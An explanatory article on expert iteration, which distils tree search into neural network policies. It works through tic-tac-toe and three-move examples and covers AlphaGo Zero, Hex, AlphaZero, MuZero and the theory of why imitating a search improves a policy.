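# Expert iteration and the distillation of tree search into neural network policies

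## What does it mean to train a network on the results of a search?

Expert iteration trains a neural network to play a game, or to solve another problem that takes a series of decisions, by making it imitate a slower program that searches through many possible continuations before choosing a move. The trained network produces a move almost at once. Researchers then use the network to guide the search, which finds better moves than before, and train the network on those moves in the next round. The best-known product of this method is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind published in 2017. Researchers now train language models by related methods.

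After this training, the network plays well even without the search, but it is much less clear what the network has learned. A small example helps, because in a small enough game we can see everything the search does.

### A position with a trap in it

Take a game of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in which crosses hold two opposite corners, noughts hold the centre, and noughts are to move.

```
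 X | . | .
---+---+---
 . | O | .
---+---+---
 . | . | X
```

Six squares are empty, two corners and four edges, and by symmetry noughts only have to choose between a corner and an edge. The corner loses, though it looks natural because it puts two noughts in line and threatens to complete the diagonal. Crosses block in the last corner, which creates two threats at once, and noughts can stop only one. After an edge move, each side has to block the other until the board is full, and the game ends in a draw.

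The root of a game tree is the present position, branches lead from each position to every position one move later, and the leaves are finished games. Here the tree is small, with six choices, then five, then four and so on, which makes at most 720 ways to fill the board. Go begins with 361 choices and can run to 300 moves. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, estimates the size of the naive tree at about 361 to the power of 300 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*. That overcounts, because many lines of play lead to the same position, but even the corrected number is too large for a computer to search exhaustively.

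A policy assigns a probability to each available action in a given state, usually written π(a|s) for action a in state s. For example, a player who knows only that corners are good might play each corner in our position with probability 0.35 and each edge with probability 0.075. A policy network is a neural network that computes such probabilities.

The value of a state is the average result of following some policy from that state onwards. Count a win for noughts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If both sides play perfectly, the corner is worth −1 and the edge 0. If both sides fill the remaining squares at random, the order turns round. Of the 120 orders in which the last five squares can fill up, noughts win 64 and lose 44 after a corner move, but win 60 and lose 48 after an edge move, so the corner is worth about 0.17 and the edge 0.10. (A value network, which estimates how well the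 game will end from a given state, therefore depends on whose games it learned from.)

### How a tree search gets out of the trap

Random play, then, recommends the losing move. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) starts from random play and corrects it by simulating lines of play over and over and spending more simulations on the moves that do well. Each simulation begins at the root and goes down through the part of the tree that the program has stored so far. At every stored position it takes the move with the highest score, and Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, give the most common formula for that score:

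r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c·√(log n(s) / n(s,a))

Here n(s) is the number of simulations that have visited the state, n(s,a) is the number that took action a there, and r(s,a) is the sum of their results. The first term is the average result so far. The second is an exploration bonus that shrinks each time the program tries the move, and the constant c sets its weight. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, plays the game out by some default rule such as random moves, and adds the result to the total for every move along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it tried most often.

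In the position above, the first few dozen simulations may well favour the corner. But the growing tree soon includes the replies, and the program chooses crosses' replies by what is good for crosses. More and more of the simulations that start with the corner then lead to the block and the double threat, so the corner's average falls towards −1 and the visits shift to the edges. After a thousand simulations, the shares might be 2 per cent for each corner and 24 per cent for each edge (these figures are invented, but the shift towards the edges is real). These shares are themselves a policy, and a far better one than the maxim about corners.

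### Working an answer out and recalling it

A child who has never learned 7 × 8 can still get the answer by adding up seven eights. This is slow, but it also works for 17 × 8. A child who has memorized the times table can answer 56 immediately. Memorizing it took hours of practice, which was worthwhile because the same products keep coming up.

Computer scientists call the second arrangement amortisation, as accountants do when they spread one large cost over many years. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes it as learning to predict the solutions to similar problems that must be solved repeatedly, using the structure they share. This can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem from scratch. *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, contrasts this with "direct" optimisation, which computes a response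 to each situation as it arises. MCTS is the standard example of direct optimisation.

The difference is easy to write down. Let Q(s,a) be the result to expect from action a in state s. A direct method solves a new problem for each state:

a*(s) = the action a with the highest Q(s,a)

During training, an amortised method solves one large problem, which is to find network parameters φ that minimise the average error between the network's output f(s; φ) and the recorded answer over a collection of solved cases. After that, it only evaluates f.

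A search finds the best move if it has enough time. Even with unlimited training time, a network trained on a fixed set of search results only learns to predict those results as well as possible, including their mistakes.

The times table comparison is misleading in one respect, because a table lists a fixed number of cases, while a game player meets positions that never occurred in training. In *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, a plain-language account of their method, Anthony, Tian and Barber stress that the network does more than look up stored moves, and that it can give quick answers on positions it has not met if the game has an underlying structure. A noughts-and-crosses network that had seen our trap on only one diagonal might still avoid it on the other. Whether it does depends on what it learned from the examples, and good scores on the training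 positions do not show whether it will.

The training step is imitation learning. An expert supplies an answer for each of many states, and an apprentice, here the neural network, learns to predict those answers. The expert may be a person, as when the first AlphaGo learned its initial policy from the recorded moves of strong human players. In expert iteration the expert is the search, so a training example might pair the board above with the visit shares of 2 and 24 per cent.

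After training, the network computes its output in a forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers. For noughts and crosses, the input could be nine numbers, one per square, and the output could be nine probabilities. The network uses the same number of layers for easy and hard positions, whereas a user can always let MCTS run longer.

Playing strength is commonly measured by Elo rating, where only the differences between ratings matter. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as that opponent, and a player rated 200 points above is expected to take about three-quarters of the total score. A player who falls into the trap above would lose games because of it only to opponents who know the reply, and a rating averages over many such differences between players.

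### From Atari to Go

In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014) used a tree search to train networks to play seven Atari 2600 video games. For most of the games, the search simulated 10,000 continuations, each up to 300 steps deep, before every action. Choosing an action this way took seconds, while the console shows 60 frames a second. The researchers ran the search for 800 plays of each game, which took a few days per game on a multicore computer. They then trained a network to predict the search's chosen action from the last four frames on the screen. The network could choose an action in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

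They also addressed a problem that arises whenever a learner copies an expert. The expert's games contain only situations that the expert gets into, and a learner that makes one mistake may end up in a very different situation. So in one version they had the half-trained network play, and used the search to find the action it would have chosen in each situation the network reached. The table gives the scores for that version. It compares them with those of DQN, the best real-time player then available, which was a network of the same design that learned from the game score instead of copying a search.

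| Game | DQN | Network trained on the search | The search itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 670 | 2,354 |

The network trained to copy the search outscored DQN in every game except Pong, where all the players come close to the maximum. Anthony and colleagues later wrote that the network "fell well short" of the search. That is a fair description of Space Invaders, where it reached less than a third of the search's score, and Breakout, where it reached about half, but in Beam Rider, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest it reached between 70 and 83 per cent. All these scores come from play that included a random action 5 per cent of the time. Without the random actions, the network scored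 20,025 in Q*bert, more than the search, but the search's score still included them, so this does not show that the network had become the better player. The shortfall is partly due to unequal information rather than imperfect imitation, because the search had access to the game's internal state while the network saw only the screen.

The network that Guo and colleagues trained on search results learned to play as the search did, including a weakness caused by the search's limited depth. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and can earn a large reward by collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. This takes longer than the search could look ahead, so the search never chose moves aimed at rescuing divers, and neither did the network.

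*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, notes that the expert in the Atari work never improved, because the search was fixed and did not use the networks it trained. In 2017, Anthony and colleagues fed the trained network back into the search and named the method expert iteration. They worked on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagonal cells. They first tried plain imitation, and this time the network roughly matched the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it. That lead of about 26 Elo points is well within chance for so few games, but the result does show that a network need not end up far weaker than the search it imitates.

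DeepMind reached the same scheme independently. Silver and Hassabis announced the Go program in *AlphaGo Zero* on 18 October 2017. Anthony and colleagues had released their first Hex results that May, after DeepMind submitted its paper but before it was published. They estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as they did.

### Conclusions, or the ability to draw them

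Jang says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he has always found it mysterious how a network of ten layers can amortise so deep a search. The noughts-and-crosses position shows why it is hard to infer the answer from play, since different processes can produce the same move. Suppose a network puts nearly all its probability on the edges in one forward pass. It may have stored the search's conclusion about this board and others like it. It may also have learned to plan, in which case it represents the corner move, the block and the double threat somewhere in its layers, and rejects the corner for that reason. Or it may do neither, and respond to some feature of the board, such as two enemy crosses in opposite corners, that usually goes with edge moves in the training data.

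*Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* argues that powerful planning inside a network is unlikely, because a forward pass has a fixed length and cannot branch as a tree search does, though it treats the question as open. One reader objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, and that the space of possible feed-forward networks is very large. Another thought that enough training could produce heuristics that appear to pursue a goal without doing any search.

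People who argue about AI risk care whether a network trained to imitate a planner learns to plan internally, because a system that searches for ways to reach a goal can, given more computation, find actions unlike any it has taken before. A system that generalises from stored answers should mostly stay close to its training data. If imitating a planner can produce another planner inside the network, good behaviour during training is weaker evidence of how the network will act in situations that training never covered.

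## How does AlphaGo Zero turn search into a policy?

The tree search in the noughts-and-crosses example relied on chance in two places. It tried new moves in no particular order, and it judged a new position by filling the rest of the board at random. AlphaGo Zero runs the same kind of search but puts a neural network in both places. For a Go position s the network computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where θ stands for the network's weights. The list p gives a probability to each of the 361 points on the board and to passing. The number v estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. One network thus serves as both policy network and value network.

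The network's input is a stack of 17 grids. Eight show the stones of the player to move in the current position and the seven before it, eight show the opponent's stones in the same positions, and one shows whose turn it is. The earlier positions matter because Go forbids some repetitions.

### A single simulation

For every move a at a stored position s, the program keeps the number of visits N(s,a), the average value Q(s,a) of the positions that those visits reached, and the prior P(s,a), which is the probability that the network gave to the move. At each stored position, a simulation now takes the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

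U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

and the sum runs over all moves b at s. U replaces the earlier exploration bonus, and like it grows slowly while the program visits other moves. What is new is the factor P. Of two moves with equally many visits, one with a prior of 0.3 gets three times the bonus of one with a prior of 0.1, so the network steers the early simulations. Its influence fades as visits accumulate, and in a long search Q decides.

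When the program adds a new position to the tree, it runs the network once on that position. The probabilities p become the priors of the moves from that position, and v replaces the result of a random play-out. The program then updates the visit counts and average values along the path as before, reversing the sign of v at alternate steps because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

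After the last simulation, the program converts the visits at the root into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply π favours the most visited move. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1.

### A hundred simulations over three moves

Take a root with three moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose that their values are 0, 0.4 and −0.2 from the start and never change, and set c to 1. (In a real search, Q starts at zero for an untried move and shifts as the tree below it grows.)

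Before the first simulation there are no visits, so every bonus is zero and B wins on value. Before the second, the sum of visits is 1. A now scores 0 + 0.6 × 1/1 = 0.6, B scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.55, and C scores −0.2 + 0.1 × 1/1 = −0.1, so the program tries A. That visit halves the factor by which A's prior counts, and the third simulation goes back to B, by 0.61 to 0.42. Carrying on in this way gives these counts:

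| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 25 | 6 | 19 | 0 |
| 50 | 9 | 40 | 1 |
| 100 | 13 | 86 | 1 |

C gets its only visit at the 44th simulation, when its growing bonus raises its score to 0.456, just above B's 0.455. At the end A and B both score about 0.43, though B's score is nearly all value and A's is all bonus. Their scores stay close because the move with the higher score gets the next visit, which lowers its bonus.

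The network gave A twice the probability of B, but the search's visit-count target, π = (0.13, 0.86, 0.01), gives B more than six times the probability of A.

### From a finished game to a change in the weights

The program plays whole games against itself, running a new search for every move and choosing the move according to π. When a game ends, it labels each position with z, which is 1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Every position then supplies a training example (s, π, z), and gradient descent changes the weights so as to reduce the loss

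l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is the cross-entropy −Σ π(a) log p(a), which is large when the network gives little probability to moves that the search visited often. The last term penalises large weights. Its coefficient c is a separate constant, which Silver and colleagues set to 0.0001.

In the three-move example, the cross-entropy between the target and the old priors is

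−(0.13 log 0.6 + 0.86 log 0.3 + 0.01 log 0.1) ≈ 1.12

with natural logarithms. It cannot fall below 0.44, the value it takes when p equals π exactly.

The network computes p from one unrestricted number per move, called a logit, by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The slope of this loss with respect to each logit is p(a) − π(a), which is 0.47 for A, −0.56 for B and 0.09 for C. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so A's logit goes down, B's goes up and C's goes down a little. If we could change the logits directly, one step of size 1 would change the probabilities to 0.38, 0.53 and 0.09 and reduce the cross-entropy to about 0.70. In practice, training changes the weights, which all positions share, so an update from one position also changes the network's output on others, for better or worse.

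The value target is much noisier. Suppose the network predicts v = 0.1 for a position that occurs in several games. In a game that the player wins, the squared error is 0.81 and training pushes v up. In one that the player loses, the error is 1.21 and training pushes v down. Over many games, the error is smallest when v equals the average result. Since the search chose the moves in those games, v comes to estimate the average result when players of the search's strength continue from that position.

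If the network learns the target exactly, its priors become 0.13, 0.86 and 0.01, and the same search with the same values gives 2, 98 and 0 visits. Silver and colleagues call MCTS a policy improvement operator, a procedure that takes a policy and returns one that chooses better actions. Here it can do that only if the values are roughly right.

C received no visits, so its target is zero and its prior will be even smaller next time. If its value of −0.2 was a mistake, the program is unlikely to correct it. AlphaGo Zero counters this by mixing random noise into the priors at the root, with 75 per cent of the weight on the network's priors and 25 per cent on the noise. The noise is concentrated on a few moves. A draw that gave 0.6 to C would raise its prior from 0.01 to about 0.16, enough for the search to examine it and still reject it if it is bad. For variety, the program also plays the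 first 30 moves of each training game at τ = 1, which in our example means choosing A 13 per cent of the time.

### Three days of self-play

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from random weights for about three days. It played 4.9 million games against itself, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds per move. At that pace, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, so a single machine would need about twelve years to play them all. Meanwhile, other machines trained the network on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, drawn from the latest 500,000 games.

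Before a new version of the network could generate training games, it played 400 games against the current best version, with both using the search, and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent. An equally strong version would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty. Whichever version was kept then generated the next 25,000 games.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

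The two programs differ in too many ways for this result to show how much the training loop contributed. Silver and colleagues also trained four network designs on the same stored games and combined each with the same search. Adding residual connections, shortcuts that carry a block's input past its layers, raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks raised it by about 600 more. Much of the margin over AlphaGo Lee may therefore come from the network's design.

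A better test of the loop compares networks of the same architecture. The researchers trained one on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, by 54.3 to 49.0 per cent. This evidently did not make it a stronger player, since AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from human players. After three hours it played like a beginner eager to capture stones, and after 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. But it was late to master ladders, which are long forced captures that can run across the whole board and are among the first things human players learn.

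In a second run, DeepMind trained a network twice as deep over 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm but started from human games and hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero used search in all these matches, and its network alone is far weaker.

### The same loop on a Hex board

Anthony and colleagues describe expert iteration more generally, without tying it to a particular search or network. Each round goes as follows:

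1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
2. The expert searches from each of these positions and supplies a target.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the targets.
4. The program builds a new expert by putting the new apprentice into the search.

How fast the policy improves depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice, and on how much of that gap the next apprentice closes. Anthony and colleagues tested the parts of expert iteration separately on 9 × 9 Hex, so their results show more about what each part contributes than AlphaGo Zero's match results do.

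AlphaGo Zero trains its network on visit counts, whereas Guo and colleagues had trained their Atari network on the chosen action alone. In our example, their method would give the target (0, 1, 0), which treats A and C as equally wrong although the search found A clearly better. The target would also be the same whether B had won by 86 visits to 13 or by 51 to 48. Visit-count targets keep this information, and the penalty for preferring the wrong one of two nearly equal moves is small.

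Anthony and colleagues trained one network on each kind of target, using 100,000 positions that plain MCTS had searched with 10,000 simulations each. The two networks were within a percentage point of each other at predicting the search's move, but the one trained on visit counts was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, or a score of about 57 per cent against the other. Its errors seem to have been less harmful. Training on another 300,000 positions, sampled from the network's own play, added 120 points and produced the network that roughly matched the search it imitated.

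They then used this network to guide the search by adding a bonus of 100 · p(a)/(n(a) + 1) to each move's score. The guided search won 97 per cent of its games against the plain search with the same number of simulations. Running the network doubled the time per simulation, but this hardly weakens the result, because the plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56 per cent of its games against the original version. The network was worth about 600 Elo points and the doubling about 42. If every further doubling added the same number of points, the plain search would need around 14 doublings, or some 16,000 times the simulations, to match the guided search.

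REINFORCE, an older method, trains a network without search. The network plays games, and training makes the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. Anthony and colleagues started REINFORCE and expert iteration from the same imitation-trained network and ran each five times. Expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner and improved steadily from round to round. They suggest that the search keeps the network from overfitting to its current opponent, because it considers several replies to each move. But they measured computation by the number of network evaluations, which leaves out the random play-outs that their search also needed.

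The researchers later added a value network, which made the expert much stronger, and the apprentice soon improved too. Apprentices from late in training, playing without search, comfortably beat earlier experts.

Their last opponent was MoHex 1.0, a search program with hand-written routines that prove some moves inferior. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. The trained search used 10,000 simulations throughout.

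| MoHex 1.0 setting | Share of games won by expert iteration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations a move | 75.3% |
| 100,000 simulations a move | 59.3% |
| 4 seconds a move, with its endgame solver | 55.6% |

In the middle match, each side played Black once for each of the 81 possible opening moves, for a total of 162 games. If the last match had the same length, a score of 55.6 per cent is not clearly different from an even result. However, some openings nearly decide the game, and playing them from both sides pulls every score towards 50 per cent. The paper first named the opponent as MoHex 2.0, which is about 250 Elo points stronger than the actual opponent on an 11 × 11 board. Anthony and colleagues corrected this, and claim only that their program is competitive with the best search programs.

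Anthony (2019) reports that a later version did beat MoHex 2.0 on the 9 × 9 board. That version adjusted the policy guiding its simulations during the search, using a method from the same family as REINFORCE, and built no search tree. So the expert does not have to be MCTS, as long as it finds better moves than the apprentice.

### How the two systems differ

AlphaGo Zero and the Hex program use the same loop and visit-count target but differ in many details, most of which Anthony and colleagues list in an appendix.

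| | Expert iteration on Hex | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Player in the training games | The network alone | The search |
| Positions used | One per game | All |
| Target for the value output | Results of the network's own games | Results of the search's games |
| Evaluation of new positions | Random play-outs, later combined with a value network | Value output only |
| Protection for neglected moves | Exploration term that gives every root move at least one try | Noise in the priors at the root |
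| Starting point | Network that imitates plain MCTS | Random weights |
| Weights at the start of a round | New | Carried over |
| Test of each new expert | None | 400 games, more than 55% to pass |
| Network | 13 convolutional layers | 39 or 79 layers, plus the output layers |

Many of these choices follow from the difference in computing power. Games played with search give better value targets than games played by the network alone, but they take thousands of times as much computation.

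Using one position per game avoids training on many near-copies of the same situation. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, presume that the extra data from using every position outweighed this benefit for DeepMind. They point out that long games dominate the training set when every position is used, and tried giving each game equal weight instead. They also tried picking examples expected to help the network learn more, and steering play towards positions where the network's output differs from the search's. Across fourteen board games, these changes brought large early gains in some games but only small gains on average, and play ended up worse in a few. How the program samples positions seems to matter less than the quality of the search's targets.

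### AlphaZero drops what is special to Go

In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They called this version AlphaZero and trained a separate network for each game. The loss stayed the same, except that z could also be 0 for a draw.

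The rules of Go are unchanged by rotation and reflection, so AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position. AlphaZero doesn't do this because it also plays chess and shogi, where pawns only move forwards. It also drops the 400-game test. Instead, it trains one network continuously and always uses the newest weights to generate the next games. The search settings are the same for all three games except for the noise, which depends on the usual number of legal moves. Each search runs 800 simulations, compared with 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero.

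| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Opponent | Stockfish 8 | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

The times are short because 5,000 TPUs generated games in parallel. The champion programs Stockfish and Elmo ran on ordinary processors with 64 threads, so the matches compare whole systems, including hardware. In Go, *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that AlphaZero slightly outperforms AlphaGo Zero without using the symmetries. But AlphaZero had roughly twice as much search to learn from, with four times the games and half the simulations per move, so its better result does not show that the symmetries were useless.

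The chess result also surprised specialists because programs based on MCTS had long been much weaker than those based on alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta search assumes the best reply at every step and skips lines that cannot affect the result. Stockfish used it to examine 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. Silver and colleagues suggest that MCTS suits a neural network better because it averages evaluations over many positions, so the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta search takes the minimum or maximum evaluation at each step, so it can carry the largest error up to the root.

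### MuZero learns the rules it searches with

AlphaZero still needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows from a move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a learned model. Their system, MuZero, has three connected networks:

- s⁰ = h(observations) turns the board or the last video frames into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
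- (r, s′) = g(s, a) predicts the immediate reward for action a and the hidden state that follows.
- (p, v) = f(s) gives a policy and a value, as in AlphaZero.

The search runs on hidden states. It consults the real game only at the root, to find out which moves are legal, and may even continue past the end of a game. No part of the training requires a hidden state to resemble a board. It only has to support correct predictions, and the loss adds these up over K + 1 points along a stretch of real play:

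l = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖², for k = 0 to K

The policy error at step k compares the predicted policy p with the visit-count target from the search that the program ran k moves later in the actual game. Schrittwieser and colleagues set the number of steps, K, to 5, so the network learns to predict search results for positions that it reaches only in its own model.

MuZero also changes selection slightly. It replaces the constant c in U with 1.25 + log((ΣN + 19,653)/19,652), which grows slowly, reaching only 1.29 after 800 simulations. Because video-game scores have no fixed range, it also rescales Q so that the lowest value in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the lowest and highest were −0.2 and 0.4, the values in our example, 0, 0.4 and −0.2, would become 0.33, 1 and 0.

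MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go searches of ten seconds, a hundred times as long as those in training, MuZero with its learned model did as well as AlphaZero with the true rules. On 57 Atari games, MuZero set new records for both the average and the median score and beat the previous best system in 42.

On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the search targets with Q-learning, which estimates action values from later rewards, and kept the network's size and the amount of training the same. That version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This agrees with the Hex comparison against REINFORCE, though it covers only one game.

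Another variant, MuZero Reanalyze, searches positions from old games again with the latest network. This improves the training targets while leaving the recorded moves unchanged, so the network can keep learning from a stored game for as long as the search keeps improving. With 200 million frames of play per game, this variant reached a median of 731 per cent of the human score, against 431 per cent for the best earlier system with the same amount of play.

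## Why does imitating a search make the policy better, and when does it fail?

Expert iteration is a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates two steps. The evaluation step computes Q^π(s,a), the average result of taking action a in state s and following the current policy π from then on. The improvement step builds a new policy π′ that takes the action with the highest Q^π in every state. The two steps then repeat with π′ as the current policy.

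The new policy cannot be worse than the old one. Suppose a player uses π′ for one move and then goes back to π. On average this does at least as well as π throughout, because π′ picks the best first move given that π follows. The same argument applies at the next state, so two moves with π′ do at least as well as one, and so on to the end of the game:

V^π(s) ≤ Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≤ … ≤ V^π′(s)

where V^π(s) is the value of s under π.

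In a two-player game the argument assumes that the opponent's policy stays fixed, and the noughts-and-crosses trap shows what can happen when it changes. If both sides play at random, the corner is worth 0.17 to noughts and the edge 0.10, so noughts choose the corner after the first round of policy iteration. That is correct against a random opponent, but the first round also improves crosses' policy. After the corner move, the block is worth 0.5 to crosses under random play, and no other reply is worth more than −0.17, so crosses now block. When the program evaluates these improved policies in the second round, the corner is worth −1 to noughts and the edge 0, so noughts switch to the edge.

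Policy iteration needs two rounds here because each round improves one move at a time and assumes that the old policy plays the rest. MCTS needs only one search because it also improves the later moves, for both sides, before it chooses the first. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) accordingly describes expert iteration as approximate policy iteration that looks many steps ahead to improve the policy, instead of taking a one-step greedy improvement. It is approximate because the network learns from a sample of positions and has to generalise to the rest, so the guarantee above no longer strictly holds.

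### The expert's lead and the share the apprentice keeps

The two limits on each round, the expert's lead over the apprentice and the share of it that the next apprentice keeps, combine roughly as follows:

new strength = old strength + share kept × expert's lead

Anthony and colleagues measured the lead for three kinds of search on 9 × 9 Hex. The simplest, Monte Carlo search, tries different first moves but plays the rest of every simulation with the unchanged network policy, so it comes close to one-step policy iteration. The second is MCTS. The third, policy gradient search, builds no tree. It starts with a copy of the policy network and plays a line of moves until the line differs from all earlier ones. The value network then evaluates the last position, and the program updates the copy's weights θ by

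θ ← θ + α·V(s_L)·Σ ∇ log π(a_i|s_i)

Here V(s_L) is that evaluation, α is a step size and the sum runs over the moves of the line. A line that ends well becomes more probable in later simulations. The program adjusts only the output layers of the policy, which cuts the computation needed for the update more than a hundredfold. The method is meant for problems in which a search rarely reaches the same position twice, for example because of dice, so statistics stored at each position are of little use.

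The table gives each search's lead over the network it used, in Elo points, with 800 simulations per move. The networks come from one training run with policy gradient search as the expert.

| Network | Monte Carlo search | Policy gradient search | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 335 | 466 | 481 |
| Halfway | 153 | 198 | 244 |
| End of training | 125 | 166 | 171 |

The margins of error are about 30 points and each row has its own scale, so small differences mean little, but the fall from the top row to the bottom is clear. Near the end, even a perfect copy of the MCTS expert would gain only 171 points, so progress slows unless the search gets longer.

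Across the six networks Anthony and colleagues tested, MCTS was on average only about 20 points stronger than policy gradient search, which was about 65 points stronger than Monte Carlo search. But the differences compounded when they used each search as the expert for a whole training run. The network trained with MCTS ended up well ahead of the one trained with policy gradient search, which was well ahead of the one trained with Monte Carlo search.

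### What the visit counts approximate

AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves inside the search looks arbitrary, and its designers did arrive at it by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Let P be the prior, q(a) the search's value for move a, N the number of simulations and |A| the number of moves. The visit shares come close to the policy y that maximises

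Σ y(a)·q(a) − λ·KL(P, y)

with

KL(P, y) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)) and λ = c·√N / (|A| + N)

The first sum is the average value of moves drawn from y. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when y equals the prior P and grows as y moves away from it, so a larger λ penalizes departures from P more heavily.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another must leave the total unchanged. This requires q(a) + λP(a)/y(a) to be the same number for every move. If we call that number α, then

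y(a) = λP(a) / (α − q(a))

and α takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. The connection with the search appears when we replace y(a) by the visit share (1 + N(a))/(|A| + N), which counts one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero. Then λP(a)/y(a) becomes c·P(a)·√N/(1 + N(a)), which is exactly AlphaZero's exploration bonus. As the visits accumulate, the scores drift towards a common value, and the visit shares drift towards y.

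In the three-move example, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, values of 0, 0.4 and −0.2, and 100 simulations, λ is 10/103, or about 0.097. The probabilities add up to 1 when α is about 0.434, which matches the score of 0.43 that A and B shared at the end of the search.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Exact solution | 0.134 | 0.851 | 0.015 |
| Share of visits | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

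The formula also shows why imitating the search helps. A policy that kept the prior would have no penalty and the prior's average value. The solution's average value minus its penalty is at least that high, and the penalty is never negative, so the solution's average value must be at least as high as the prior's. In the example, the average value rises from 0.10 to 0.34. In long searches, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the prior matters less as the search continues. After 10,000 simulations, B would get 98 per cent of the probability, close to the greedy choice of ordinary policy iteration.

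The argument relies on correct values q and on enough simulations for the visits to approach the solution. Either condition can fail.

### When the target is worse than the prior

Suppose the same priors apply, but C wins the game and has a value of 1, while A and B have a value of 0. The program can run only two simulations and treats an untried move as having a value of 0. Both simulations go to A or B, so the target gives C a probability of 0. A network that learned this target exactly would never win, whereas the old policy won 10 per cent of the time by playing C. Under AlphaZero's rule, C cannot get its first visit before the eighth simulation.

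*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) addresses this failure by sampling the moves to search from the prior without replacement, so that no move is drawn twice. To sample this way, the program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each move's logit and takes the moves with the highest totals. After the search, it adds an increasing function of each searched move's value to that move's total and plays the move with the highest result.

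This cannot lower the average value if the values are correct. Before the values are added, the move with the highest total is an ordinary draw from the prior, and another move can overtake it only if its value is higher. In the example, two draws include C with probability 0.29. If the values are weighted heavily enough, the program plays C whenever C is in the sample, so the average value rises from 0.10 to 0.29 with the same two simulations. The programs in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* matched the best earlier results on Go, chess and Atari, and improved significantly on them when planning with few simulations.

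Another remedy, from Grill and colleagues, is to train the network on the exact solution y instead of the visit shares. They tested it with a scaled-down MuZero on Ms. Pacman, where the player has up to 18 actions. With 5 simulations per move, the new target accounted for most of a large improvement. With 50, changing the target made no noticeable difference, because the visit shares were already close to the solution.

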